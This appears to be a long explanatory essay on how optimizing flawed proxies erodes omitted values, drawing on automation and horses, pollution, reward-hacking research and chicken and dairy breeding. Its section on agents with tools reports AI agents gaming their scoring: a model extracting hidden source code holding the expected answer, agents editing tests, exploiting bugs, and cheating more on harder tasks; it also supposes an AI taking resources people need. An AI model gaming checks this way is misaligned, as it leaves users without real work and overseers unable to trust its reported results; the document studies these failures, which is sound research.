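The table shows the resulting y, with a minimum of zero.

| Elasticity between y and machines (θ) | Budget 100, a = 1 | Budget 1,000, a = 1 | Budget 1,000, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 150 | 228 |
| 1 | 15 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 15 | 150 | 27 |
| 5 | 15 | 150 | 0.03 |

On a given budget, better machines raise y if θ is below 1 and lower it if θ is above 1. If the budget also grows, y falls in the long run only if (θ − 1) times the growth rate of a exceeds the growth rate of the budget. If a and the budget grow at the same rate, y eventually falls when θ is above 2, but it may rise for a long time first, because better machines hardly affect y while they do little of the work. With equal growth rates and θ at 5, y rises until machines take a quarter of the spending on this job, then falls.

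Economists use the same kind of formula for human labor. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) describes two forces from Acemoglu and Restrepo's work. Automation displaces workers from some tasks, but it also raises output, which increases demand for labor elsewhere. The elasticity between capital and labor determines which force is stronger. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI capital raises wages when AI is a poor enough substitute for labor and lowers them when it is a good substitute, even an imperfect one.

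The right elasticity for AI is much less clear. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) works through examples with elasticities of 0.5 and 5, which give opposite results in the table above, but these are illustrations, not estimates. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that the elasticity between capital and labor in the whole economy may differ substantially from the elasticity between AI and labor in a particular firm or sector, which is the one needed to predict what happens to workers.

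### The working horse

American horses and mules went through both stages. Their number rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railroads replaced the stagecoach, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* The historian Matthew Lowenstein explains that railroads took over long journeys but increased traffic so much that the extra demand for short hauls more than made up for the loss. On farms, the number of horses and mules grew with cropland area until about 1918, according to statisticians at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Their counts below show what happened next. The counts are for January 1 of each year, except the tractor figures for 1930 and 1950, which come from censuses taken that April.

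| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Tractors on farms (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.2 | 0.001 |
| 1918 | 26.7 | 0.085 |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| 1952 | 6.3 | 4.2 |

Farming didn't shrink nearly as much over this period. The statisticians calculated that farmers would have needed 19.25 million work animals in 1952 to have as many per acre of harvested crops as in 1920. They had 5.9 million, a shortfall of about 3.5 animals per tractor. Cars and trucks contributed to the decline, but the statisticians thought tractors were largely responsible. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, cites a 1943 study in the South in which using tractors instead of mules for certain operations cut operating expenses per acre by up to half.

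The number of horses and mules on farms fell largely because farmers stopped breeding replacements. They raised about 120,000 colts in 1951, about 5 percent as many as in 1916. Many of the older animals went to slaughter. Csorba reports that about 40 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms between 1948 and 1958 became animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. According to Marketplace (2013), 3.1 million were left by 1960, and the USDA then stopped collecting the data.

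In *Horses*, Jones writes, "Progress in engines was steady. Equivalence to horses was sudden." This matches the example in which y collapsed as soon as a passed 1, but Jones overstates the speed. He claims that 90 percent of US horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, whereas the USDA's farm counts fell by 59 percent in those years. A fall of nearly 90 percent took from 1918 to 1960. The decline was slower partly because tractors became worthwhile at different times on different farms. Csorba found that work animals lasted longest in parts of the South where labor was cheap and many farmers grew too little cotton or tobacco to afford a tractor.

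A common measure of productivity would have made the horses look more valuable as farmers got rid of them. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, the economist Wassily Leontief (1979) points out that a constant harvest divided by the number of horses rises as the number of horses falls. Likewise, in the example with machines, output per unit of health jumps from 1.8 to 55.8 when the optimizer stops needing health.

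### Whether people are like horses

Leontief argued that computers would diminish the role of people in production as tractors had diminished the role of horses. The argument appears in his chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The website Fabius Maximus reposted the chapter in 2015. Lower wages could only delay the change. Farmers could have postponed the switch to tractors by feeding their horses less, but tractors kept improving, and horses need a minimum amount of food. In the example where machines improve by 3 percent a year, making y a fifth cheaper postpones the switch by about seven and a half years.

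Lowenstein applies the comparison to human survival. He argues that people like horses enough to keep some, but not enough to set aside huge areas of land forever to grow their feed. An AI with its own goals would have a similar incentive to take the resources people need, even if it had nothing against people. He adds that some people in the nineteenth century expected canals, railroads or bicycles to replace the horse. They underestimated how hard that would be, but horses were eventually replaced, so technology's long history of raising the demand for labor doesn't settle whether it will continue to do so.

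Others compare people to coal rather than horses. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, argues that cheaper professional work will expand the market for it and create more jobs, just as Britain burned more coal when steam engines began to use it more efficiently (Fortune, 2026), an effect known as the Jevons paradox. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, accepts the comparison for occupations that can use AI as a complement, such as software engineering, but only in the short to medium run. He thinks any given set of tasks can become "horse-like" over longer periods, as people's basic needs are met and substitutes improve.

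The economist John Horton objects that horses were replaced because they were so specialized. They could only push and pull, whereas most low-skilled jobs today require a mix of abilities. In the model, people supply many kinds of y, and machines have to become cheaper than people at each of them. That could greatly slow the decline, but it prevents the decline only if there is some work that machines never do more cheaply.

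Brynjolfsson and McAfee think some demand for human labor will remain because people want certain things from other people, such as a live performance, a coach's encouragement or a bartender's hospitality. They don't rely on the more common argument that human wants are unlimited, since demand for transportation grew enormously without preserving the demand for horses. They accept that demand for human labor may decline overall. Even then, people could protect themselves by owning capital, voting or revolting, which horses couldn't do.

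Leontief agreed about voting, writing in the 1983 chapter that the outcome would have been very different if horses could have voted, and that the country could certainly have afforded to keep 20 million unemployed horses at pasture.

Unlike complementarity, which makes people useful to the optimizer, votes and property protect people by letting them change its proxy, set a minimum for what they value, or live on income from capital. This can work even when production no longer needs anyone, provided that people still have enough power to insist on it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of every known society has owned little more than 5 percent of the wealth. Brynjolfsson (2022) later warned of a "Turing Trap", in which power is so concentrated that people without it have no way to improve their situation.

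The horse is good evidence that an attribute can grow with the economy for a long time and then lose its protection within a few decades, even as output keeps rising. It's much weaker evidence about what will happen to people, since nothing else protected horses once farmers stopped needing them. People may also be able to influence what kind of growth they get. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, in an essay discussed by Conversable Economist (2026), argue for "pro-worker" technologies, which make human skills more valuable. In the model, that means making y more productive instead of raising a.

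### By-products that damage an omitted attribute

Production can also damage an omitted attribute directly. A factory that emits smoke makes the air dirtier with every unit it produces, even though clean air takes nothing from the factory's budget.

Suppose air quality is y = 20 − 0.2x, where x is output, and y has a minimum of 1. The factory can produce as much x as its budget allows. Since lowering y frees no resources, Theorem 1 does not apply, and on a small budget y stays well above its minimum. Growth then brings it down:

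| Budget and output | Air quality | True utility (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 22.4 |
| 95 | 1 | 9.7 |
| 500 | 1 | 22.4 |

Growth makes people better off until the budget reaches 50, then worse off until it reaches 95. At 95, growth itself has caused a corner solution, in which the air can't get any dirtier. Further growth then makes people better off again, but the budget has to reach 500 before they are as well off as they were at 50.

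The omitted attribute falls faster when a harmful by-product adds to the competition for resources. In the earlier example, where the frontier grew while the robot optimized, x and y both started at 5, y had a minimum of 1, and an efficient robot raised x by 1 a year. If each extra unit of x also destroys half a unit of y, the times change as follows.

| Growth of the budget per year | Years until y reaches its minimum, competition only | Years with the by-product |
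|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | Never | 8 |
| 1.5 | Never | Never |

More generally, suppose each extra unit of x destroys k units of y, the robot raises x by v a year, and the budget grows by g a year. Then y reaches its minimum in 4/((1 + k)v − g) years. To prevent this, the budget has to grow by at least (1 + k)v a year, because growth has to cover repairing the damage as well as the extra x. That rate is enough only because an efficient robot uses slack to keep y close to its starting level. A robot that made no repairs would let y fall by k for every extra unit of x, however much slack it had.

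Some of the harm from recommender systems seems to be of this kind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that ranking content by engagement contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarization. Addiction is more plausibly a by-product of whatever keeps users watching than a way to free up space on the screen. If so, a larger screen or a longer day would not relieve it.

A by-product can also damage something that production needs. If smoke makes the factory's workers ill, the owner has a reason to reduce it, though only until a further reduction would take away more output than healthier workers would add. That reason disappears if machines replace the workers.

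Growth may also bring cleaner methods, but if output grows by 3 percent a year, damage per unit has to fall by more than about 2.9 percent a year for total damage to decline. An optimizer that ignores air quality will adopt a cleaner method only if it is also cheaper, so we have to measure pollution to know whether it actually falls as output grows.

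## Experiments that gave trained agents more options

Researchers have trained agents on flawed measures and recorded what happened to the true objective as the agents became more capable. In these experiments, an agent can become more capable by searching harder through the options it already has, because it trains for longer or has a larger network. It can also gain new options from finer controls, new tools or more resources. Only new options correspond to an expanding frontier, since harder search corresponds to the robot's movement along a fixed one.

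Searching harder and expanding the budget can have opposite effects on true utility. In the recommender example, searching harder on a fixed budget leaves true utility below its starting level, while a complete search on four times the budget leaves it well above that level. So if true performance falls as an agent searches harder in an experiment, we can infer little about whether it would fall as the economy grew.

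### How new options can make a safe proxy unsafe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, provide a theory of what new options do. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses a numerical reward to learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the functions rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true one.

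Adding policies to the set can make an unhackable proxy hackable by introducing a pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. A proxy that is already hackable stays hackable, because the pair that made it so is still in the set.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point per clean room, and the proxy counts only the attic. Suppose we add a battery that lasts for one room. Cleaning the attic then earns a true reward and a proxy reward of 1, and no other option has a higher true reward, so the proxy is unhackable. If the battery lasts for two rooms, the robot could clean the bedroom and kitchen, for a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 0. Switching from that to cleaning only the attic would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

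People are not worse off with the larger battery, because the robot still cleans at least the attic. But ideal loss, which was zero, can now be as high as 1.

A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable with either battery, because the kitchen, the one room it omits, is never worth more than either of the others. But a robot with a two-room battery would never clean the kitchen under this proxy, so an omitted attribute can end at its minimum even when the proxy is unhackable. No value is lost in this example, because any two clean rooms are worth the same.

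Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. If the agent can adjust its behavior continuously, for example by changing the probability of each action, no such proxy exists. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the agent can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction, and the two rewards increase in different directions, some shift raises one reward and lowers the other. For example, the proxy for the attic and bedroom is hackable if the agent can randomize. Switching from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic half of the time raises the expected proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the expected true reward from 1 to 0.5.

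*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues partly agree. The definition counts behavior with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, even if no agent would find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids some of this strictness by proving that its proxy is unhackable on a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the proxy's optimal policy. The theorem therefore shows that new options can remove a guarantee, but not how often harm follows.

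### Nine flawed proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured how often it does. They trained agents in four simulated environments:

- On a highway, the agent controls a few cars among many that drive like people.
- In an epidemic, it sets social-distancing rules for a population modeled on Austin, Texas.
- In the glucose environment, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.
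- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane.

They wrote nine flawed proxies and checked whether the true reward fell as the agents became more capable.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures velocity instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
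| Traffic | Measures velocity only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for only one of the four proxies that had the right attributes but the wrong weights, and for four of the other five. This fits the earlier argument that including every attribute in the proxy helps even if the weights are wrong, though nine cases are too few to establish it.

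Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. On the highway, agents with small networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars, while agents with larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp. Average velocity rose because the many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, but average commuting time also rose because the stopped cars never arrived. In the epidemic, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the public would have seen strict rules before seeing many sick people. In the glucose task, agents with larger networks reduced the patient's risk by using more insulin, which cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

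In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply at some network size. Pan and colleagues call this drop a phase transition. Workers' health fell just as suddenly in the earlier example with machines. A designer who extrapolated from smaller agents would not have predicted the drop. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have helped much, since it was positive in most cases where harm occurred.

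One of the harmless cases looks like complementarity. An agent rewarded for surviving in Riverraid without shooting also scored well in the game, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints. Some agents instead exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

These results don't separate harder search from new options. Pan and colleagues define optimization power as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to", and a larger network can both represent more policies and find good ones more easily. Of the three other things they varied, training time in Riverraid is the clearest case of harder search. Longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though the table lists the proxy's flaw, giving smooth movement too little weight, as harmless. Harm can therefore depend on which kind of capability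 grows. More testing for infection gave the epidemic agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly while the proxy stayed about the same.

The last variation, action resolution, comes closest to enlarging the feasible set. Pan and colleagues rounded the traffic agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of some step, and made the step smaller while keeping the network the same size. Halving the step keeps every old option and adds new ones between them. As the step shrank, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. They show this in a graph but don't state the size of the fall.

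People lost while the agent gained almost nothing, and the recommender example shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot has a budget of 100 and can set each attribute only to multiples of some step size.

| Step | Highest proxy score | Highest true utility at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 14 | 16 |
| None | 14.14 | 14.14 |

With a step of 5, the state (5, 5, 5, 5) has the highest possible proxy score and is also the best state for people. With a step of 1, the robot can make smaller trades, which leaves little diversity or well-being. Removing the step raises the proxy by 1 percent and can lower true utility by 12 percent. Coarse control protects the attributes the proxy omits by making the last trades impossible, and better technology usually makes control finer.

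Pan and colleagues' test has two weaknesses as evidence about growth. The agent got finer control but no more road or cars, so the change filled in the existing frontier without moving it outward. Finer control also changes how hard a good policy is to learn, so part of the fall could come from training.

### Harder search among the same options

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separated harder search from added options more cleanly. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict its preferences. In one experiment, they had a language model generate n answers to a question and selected the one the proxy scored highest. Raising n adds no options, since the language model could already have generated any of the answers.

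Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. The true score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then predicted the results up to 60,000. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the formula was d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

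Gao and colleagues disagree with Pan and colleagues on network size. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true scores at almost the same distance from their starting policies, and had almost the same gap between proxy and true scores. Larger models gained less from optimization because they started out better, but they did not exploit the proxy more.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the true reward rises and then falls as an agent optimizes a proxy harder. They generated many small environments, such as grids and trees, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, and found this pattern in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Harder search on a flawed proxy was therefore usually harmless here, but these proxies were random mixtures and did not systematically leave out an attribute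 that competes for resources.

Their explanation resembles the recommender robot's path, first through slack and then along the frontier. The possible frequencies of each action in each state form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. The agent first moves straight through the interior in the proxy reward's direction, which raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When it reaches a face, it has to turn, and moving along the face may lower the true reward. If the solid expanded evenly around the starting point, the path would stretch in proportion, so the gain in true reward and any later fall would both be larger.

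Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping optimization before the true reward falls. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, given a correct limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. But it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the agent has to stop as soon as any true reward within that angle could fall.

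Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer models and a 70-billion-parameter judge. They asked how far a designer can safely push a proxy trained on M comparisons between answers. In their theoretical model, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true reward among answers, K is the KL divergence the designer allows, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence can't raise this limit.

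They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score at each value of M. The predicted √(log M) curve explained between 94.7 and 99.2 percent of the variation, depending on the proxy and the noise in the comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about as well. On either curve, the returns to more data diminish quickly, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by only about 40 percent.

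The total number of possible answers does not appear in the limit, so if p stays the same, adding options can't raise the limit unless people also compare more of them. This agrees with the earlier example of translation quality.

### Agents with computers and tools

A language-model agent that can run programs has far more options than a simulated car, and some of them may let it affect how it is scored. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot's score rises only if a named attribute rises, but an agent that can edit its own tests may score well without raising anything that people value. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a milder case, in which agents that use search engines and other tools influence the sources used to compute their reward.

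*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward from an environment with too few constraints, such as one with a bug, though it calls the boundary fuzzy. Giving an agent new tools can make its environment harder to constrain even if the reward stays the same.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

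| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. Still, the first and last differ by a factor of more than 20, which shows how far a score can be from the intended achievement when an agent has this many options. METR didn't vary the options, so the result doesn't show that fewer options would have reduced the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

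*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) varied the options available to language-model agents with tools by "hardening" their environment, which meant closing off simple exploits. The rate of reward hacking fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The agents completed as many tasks as before. This is good evidence that some options serve only to exploit the measure, and that designers who know about them can remove them with little loss of performance. Options that growth creates are harder to handle this way because many of them are also useful, as sonar is when it helps fishermen avoid rocks as well as find the last fish.

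*SpecBench* (2026) conflicts with the idea that more capable agents do more harm. It gave coding agents visible tests to pass and measured how much worse their programs did on hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some. The result probably differs from Pan and colleagues' highway experiment because a program that works also passes the visible tests, so skill raises both scores, whereas the highway agent could raise average velocity by leaving its own passengers stranded.

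Agents also seem to cheat more when a task is harder for them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games, and most cheated more as the games became harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, even models that never cheated on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions. A more skilled agent may therefore cheat less on today's tasks but resume cheating when people give it more ambitious ones.

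Cheating can also displace real improvement during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), true reward stopped rising for two models when they began to cheat, and it fell for two others.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who keep optimizing rewards have to prevent reward hacking by restricting the set of policies or limiting optimization. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study when such limits are necessary. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brings them about. They call performance catastrophic if it is below a threshold that even an agent acting without any information would reach.

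They prove that a proxy can keep a highly capable agent above this threshold only if the proxy contains at least D/p bits of information about what people value. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer.

In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose 1 outcome in 100 is safe, 1 in a million is attainable, and the designer wants at least an even chance of a safe outcome. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits. Most of these bits cover contingencies, because the designer doesn't know in advance which safe outcomes will be attainable.

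If growth made 1 outcome in 1,000 attainable, this minimum would fall to about 2,300 bits, because the designer would need fewer alternatives. But a proxy can contain more information than the minimum and still be unsafe. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, but it is still very pessimistic for something like air quality, where a little more pollution is usually only a little worse.

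Their result on limiting capabilities is more encouraging. For any limit above zero on how much information a proxy can contain, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive level of optimization pressure that together do better than an agent acting without information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof assumes only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. It doesn't provide a way to find the right proxy or the right pressure.

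The limit in this theorem combines both kinds of restriction. A penalty keeps the agent's choices close to an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, which limits how strongly it can favor a high proxy score. The penalty is infinite for any policy outside that mixture, so the agent also loses every other option. If growth adds policies that would do badly without information, the limit excludes them, even those an informed agent could have used well.

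### When legitimate work pays better

The objection from growth was that abundance would relieve the pressure on attributes the proxy omits. An experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) partly supports this. During training, small language models sometimes stopped cheating, solved problems legitimately for a while, and then went back to cheating. When the tasks were easier, Phi-4-mini never went back, but the less successful Llama-3.2-3B still did. A second experiment capped how many correct solutions could count toward each training update. Lowering the cap from 50 to 10 made both models return to cheating sooner.

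So a scarcity of legitimate reward can lead an agent to exploit its proxy, and making legitimate reward more available can reduce the exploitation. But in these tasks a correct solution already earns the reward, and cheating on the same problem adds little. The reward therefore works much like a capped one, whereas the recommender's proxy has no cap.

Few of these experiments let an agent's resources grow while its skill stays fixed. A closer test would add lanes to Pan and colleagues' highway and retrain the agent each time until it came equally close to the highest possible proxy score. Otherwise, a change in the true reward might come from how well the agent searched, not from the added lanes. Even this test would have a single agent and a true reward that the researchers wrote. None of the experiments measures an economy, where many organizations pursue different proxies and people can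 respond when they notice a loss.

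## Records from livestock breeding and air pollution

Livestock breeders and factory owners have raised output for decades under measures that left out things people value. Neither case involves an AI system or a single optimizer; several companies breed chickens for competing farmers, and thousands of firms burn coal. Records from these industries can therefore show whether omitted attributes decline in practice and whether they recover once someone identifies them, but not where a more thorough optimizer would have stopped.

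### Chickens bred for growth

Poultry breeding comes close to optimizing a single number. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that poultry breeders had selected almost entirely for body weight at a given age.

Researchers at the University of Alberta raised three strains of chicken on the same feed, with 180 chicks of each. Breeders had stopped selecting the first strain in 1957 and the second in 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At 56 days the birds weighed 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams on average. Since they shared feed and housing, most of the difference must be genetic, although the feed was designed for modern birds. In their first six weeks the 1957 birds also used about 2.9 kilograms of feed per kilogram gained, compared with 1.7 for the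 2005 birds, though some of that gap is feed the older strain spilled.

The birds' health got worse. Rauw and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared a commercial strain from 1991 with one unselected since 1957. By 42 days, 9.7 percent of the commercial birds had died, against 2.2 percent of the others. A defect in which cartilage at the top of the shin bone fails to harden affected 47.5 percent of the commercial birds and 1.2 percent of the others. The two strains came from different populations, so selection may not fully explain these large differences.

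The best figures for commercial farms come from a survey that the British government commissioned. Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, studied 176 flocks belonging to five companies that produced more than half of Britain's broilers (chickens raised for meat). Shortly before slaughter, trained veterinarians watched about 51,000 birds walk and scored each from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). They gave 27.6 percent of the birds a 3 or worse, and studies with painkillers suggest that birds with such scores can be in pain. About 3.3 percent could hardly walk or could not stand. The true figures were probably higher, because farms had already culled some lame birds and only companies that volunteered took part.

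The survey shows a trade-off between walking and growth. Birds walked better in flocks that had longer dark periods, ate some whole wheat or got broken feed pellets. Knowles and colleagues think all three helped by slowing growth, and they expect that most changes that would improve the birds' legs would also reduce production. The survey has no baseline from the 1950s, so it can't show that walking got worse.

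Some flocks seem to have been inside the frontier, though. On first visits, 8.5 percent of one company's birds scored 3 or worse, compared with 23 to 30 percent at the other four. Unless that company's birds also grew more slowly, its competitors could have had sounder birds without giving up much.

Leg health appears to have fallen, but it did not reach its minimum. Most birds could still walk reasonably well, and breeders have a reason to keep it that way, since a bird that can't reach the feeder stops growing. Breeders also have to select for fertility, because they sell chicks. According to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* (2025), breeding companies select the male line mainly for growth and efficiency but the female line for reproduction as well, even though these goals tend to conflict.

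Turkeys are the closest case to a corner solution in the breeding record, because technology removed that kind of protection. Rauw and colleagues report that selection made male turkeys so heavy that they injured the hens' backs and could no longer mate naturally. Artificial insemination replaced natural mating, so breeders could keep selecting for weight. The birds' ability to mate fell to its minimum, much as the number of farm horses collapsed after tractors arrived.

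*Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* (2018) estimates that a slower-growing bird, bred for better welfare (the omitted attribute) and slaughtered at 56 days, would need 27 percent more feed energy to reach the same weight as a fast-growing bird. It also estimates that breeders could shorten the fast-growing bird's life by only another 1.2 days before reaching an apparent biological limit. If that's right, further selection for speed would gain little, though breeders could select for another trait, such as breast yield.

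The benefits of slower growth are less certain than its drawbacks. In *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics* (2022), slower-growing birds walked better and had fewer foot sores, but results on leg disorders were mixed. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* (2026) found leg disorders in more than 10 percent of birds that died or were culled on Danish farms, with no significant difference between production types.

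### Do the traits compete for resources?

Rauw and colleagues explain the side effects with resource allocation theory, which other animal scientists had developed over several decades. An animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, so whatever one process uses is unavailable to the rest. Natural selection balances these processes, but a breeder who selects for one trait shifts resources toward it. Rauw and colleagues think the first traits to lose resources are most likely those missing from the breeding goal. This is close to the exchange in the proof of Theorem 1, where the optimizer reduces an omitted attribute to increase a named one.

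In the theory, fitness is the product of components such as the number of litters and the average litter size, while total resource use is the sum of what each component uses. A breeder who maximizes one component leaves fitness well below its peak, as in the earlier example where true utility was a geometric mean.

The theory has its own version of the challenge from growth. In 1963 the geneticist J. M. Rendel suggested that when two traits share resources, an increase in resources will raise both, so the traits will rise and fall together and trade off only when resources are scarce. Domestication gave animals more resources, since they no longer had to search for food or fight off predators. But later researchers in this tradition think many domesticated animals have probably reached resource limits again. Rauw and colleagues accept that richer feed or cleaner housing may prevent some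 side effects, but note that such improvements are costly and limited.

Geneticists have other explanations that do not involve scarcity. Genes for two traits may sit close together on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit both (linkage), or a single gene may affect both traits (pleiotropy). If linkage caused the weak legs, better feed would not help, but breeders might eventually find birds in which the two genes had separated. Pleiotropy is harder to distinguish from competition for resources, because a single gene can affect both traits by directing nutrients to breast muscle instead of bone.

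A third possibility is that weak legs are a by-product of fast growth, as smoke is of factory production. A heavy bird puts a large load on bones that are only a few weeks old. In the British survey, flocks fed whole pellets, which let birds eat faster, walked worse. This fits the by-product explanation better than a shortage of nutrients, since flocks that ate more should then have walked better. In the model, a larger budget can relieve competition between attributes but makes a by-product worse. Growing feed supplies therefore give little reason to expect better legs.

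*Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* (2026) reports that the main breast muscle makes up about 9 percent of body mass at five weeks in a line unselected since the 1950s, and nearly 18 percent in a modern one. Drumsticks became a smaller share of body mass over roughly the same period. That decline does not by itself show competition, because shares must sum to 100 percent, and some other part's share had to shrink as the breast muscle's grew, whatever the cause.

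*Impacts of genetic selection* concerns muscle, but the same question arises about the heart. Rauw and colleagues cite findings that faster-growing birds have smaller hearts and lungs for their size, and suggest that a shortage of oxygen leads to heart failure. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (2026) warns against concluding that rapid growth inevitably has this effect. *Feed efficiency and resource allocation trade-offs* makes the more general point that the theory can guide breeders only if it yields testable predictions. A theory that predicts only that something else will suffer can explain almost any decline after the fact.

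### Milk yield and fertility

Dutch dairy cows gave about 4,030 kilograms of milk per lactation in 1950 and 7,220 in 1996, according to figures that Rauw and colleagues collected. Better feeding and management contributed to the increase, as did breeding programs, most of which selected mainly for yield.

The effect on fertility seems to have come late. Studies with data from before 1970 mostly found little or no relationship between a cow's milk yield and her fertility. After 1975, as yields rose, researchers more often found that high-yielding cows were less fertile. An efficient robot would produce the same sequence, since it uses up slack before it cuts anything. Cows in early lactation now commonly burn body fat because they can't eat enough to cover the milk they produce, so the slack appears to be gone. Still, better records could have made an old relationship easier to see.

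Selection experiments avoid some of the problems with farm records, but there have been few of them, and they disagree:

| Breed and number of records | Milk, selected and control cows (kg) | Days from calving to conception, selected and control |
|---|---|---|
| Holstein, 20 | 10,814 and 6,912 | 217 and 74 |
| Jersey, 1,056 | 6,594 and 5,528 | 110 and 99 |
| Holstein, 625 | 9,100 and 6,883 | No significant difference in trend |

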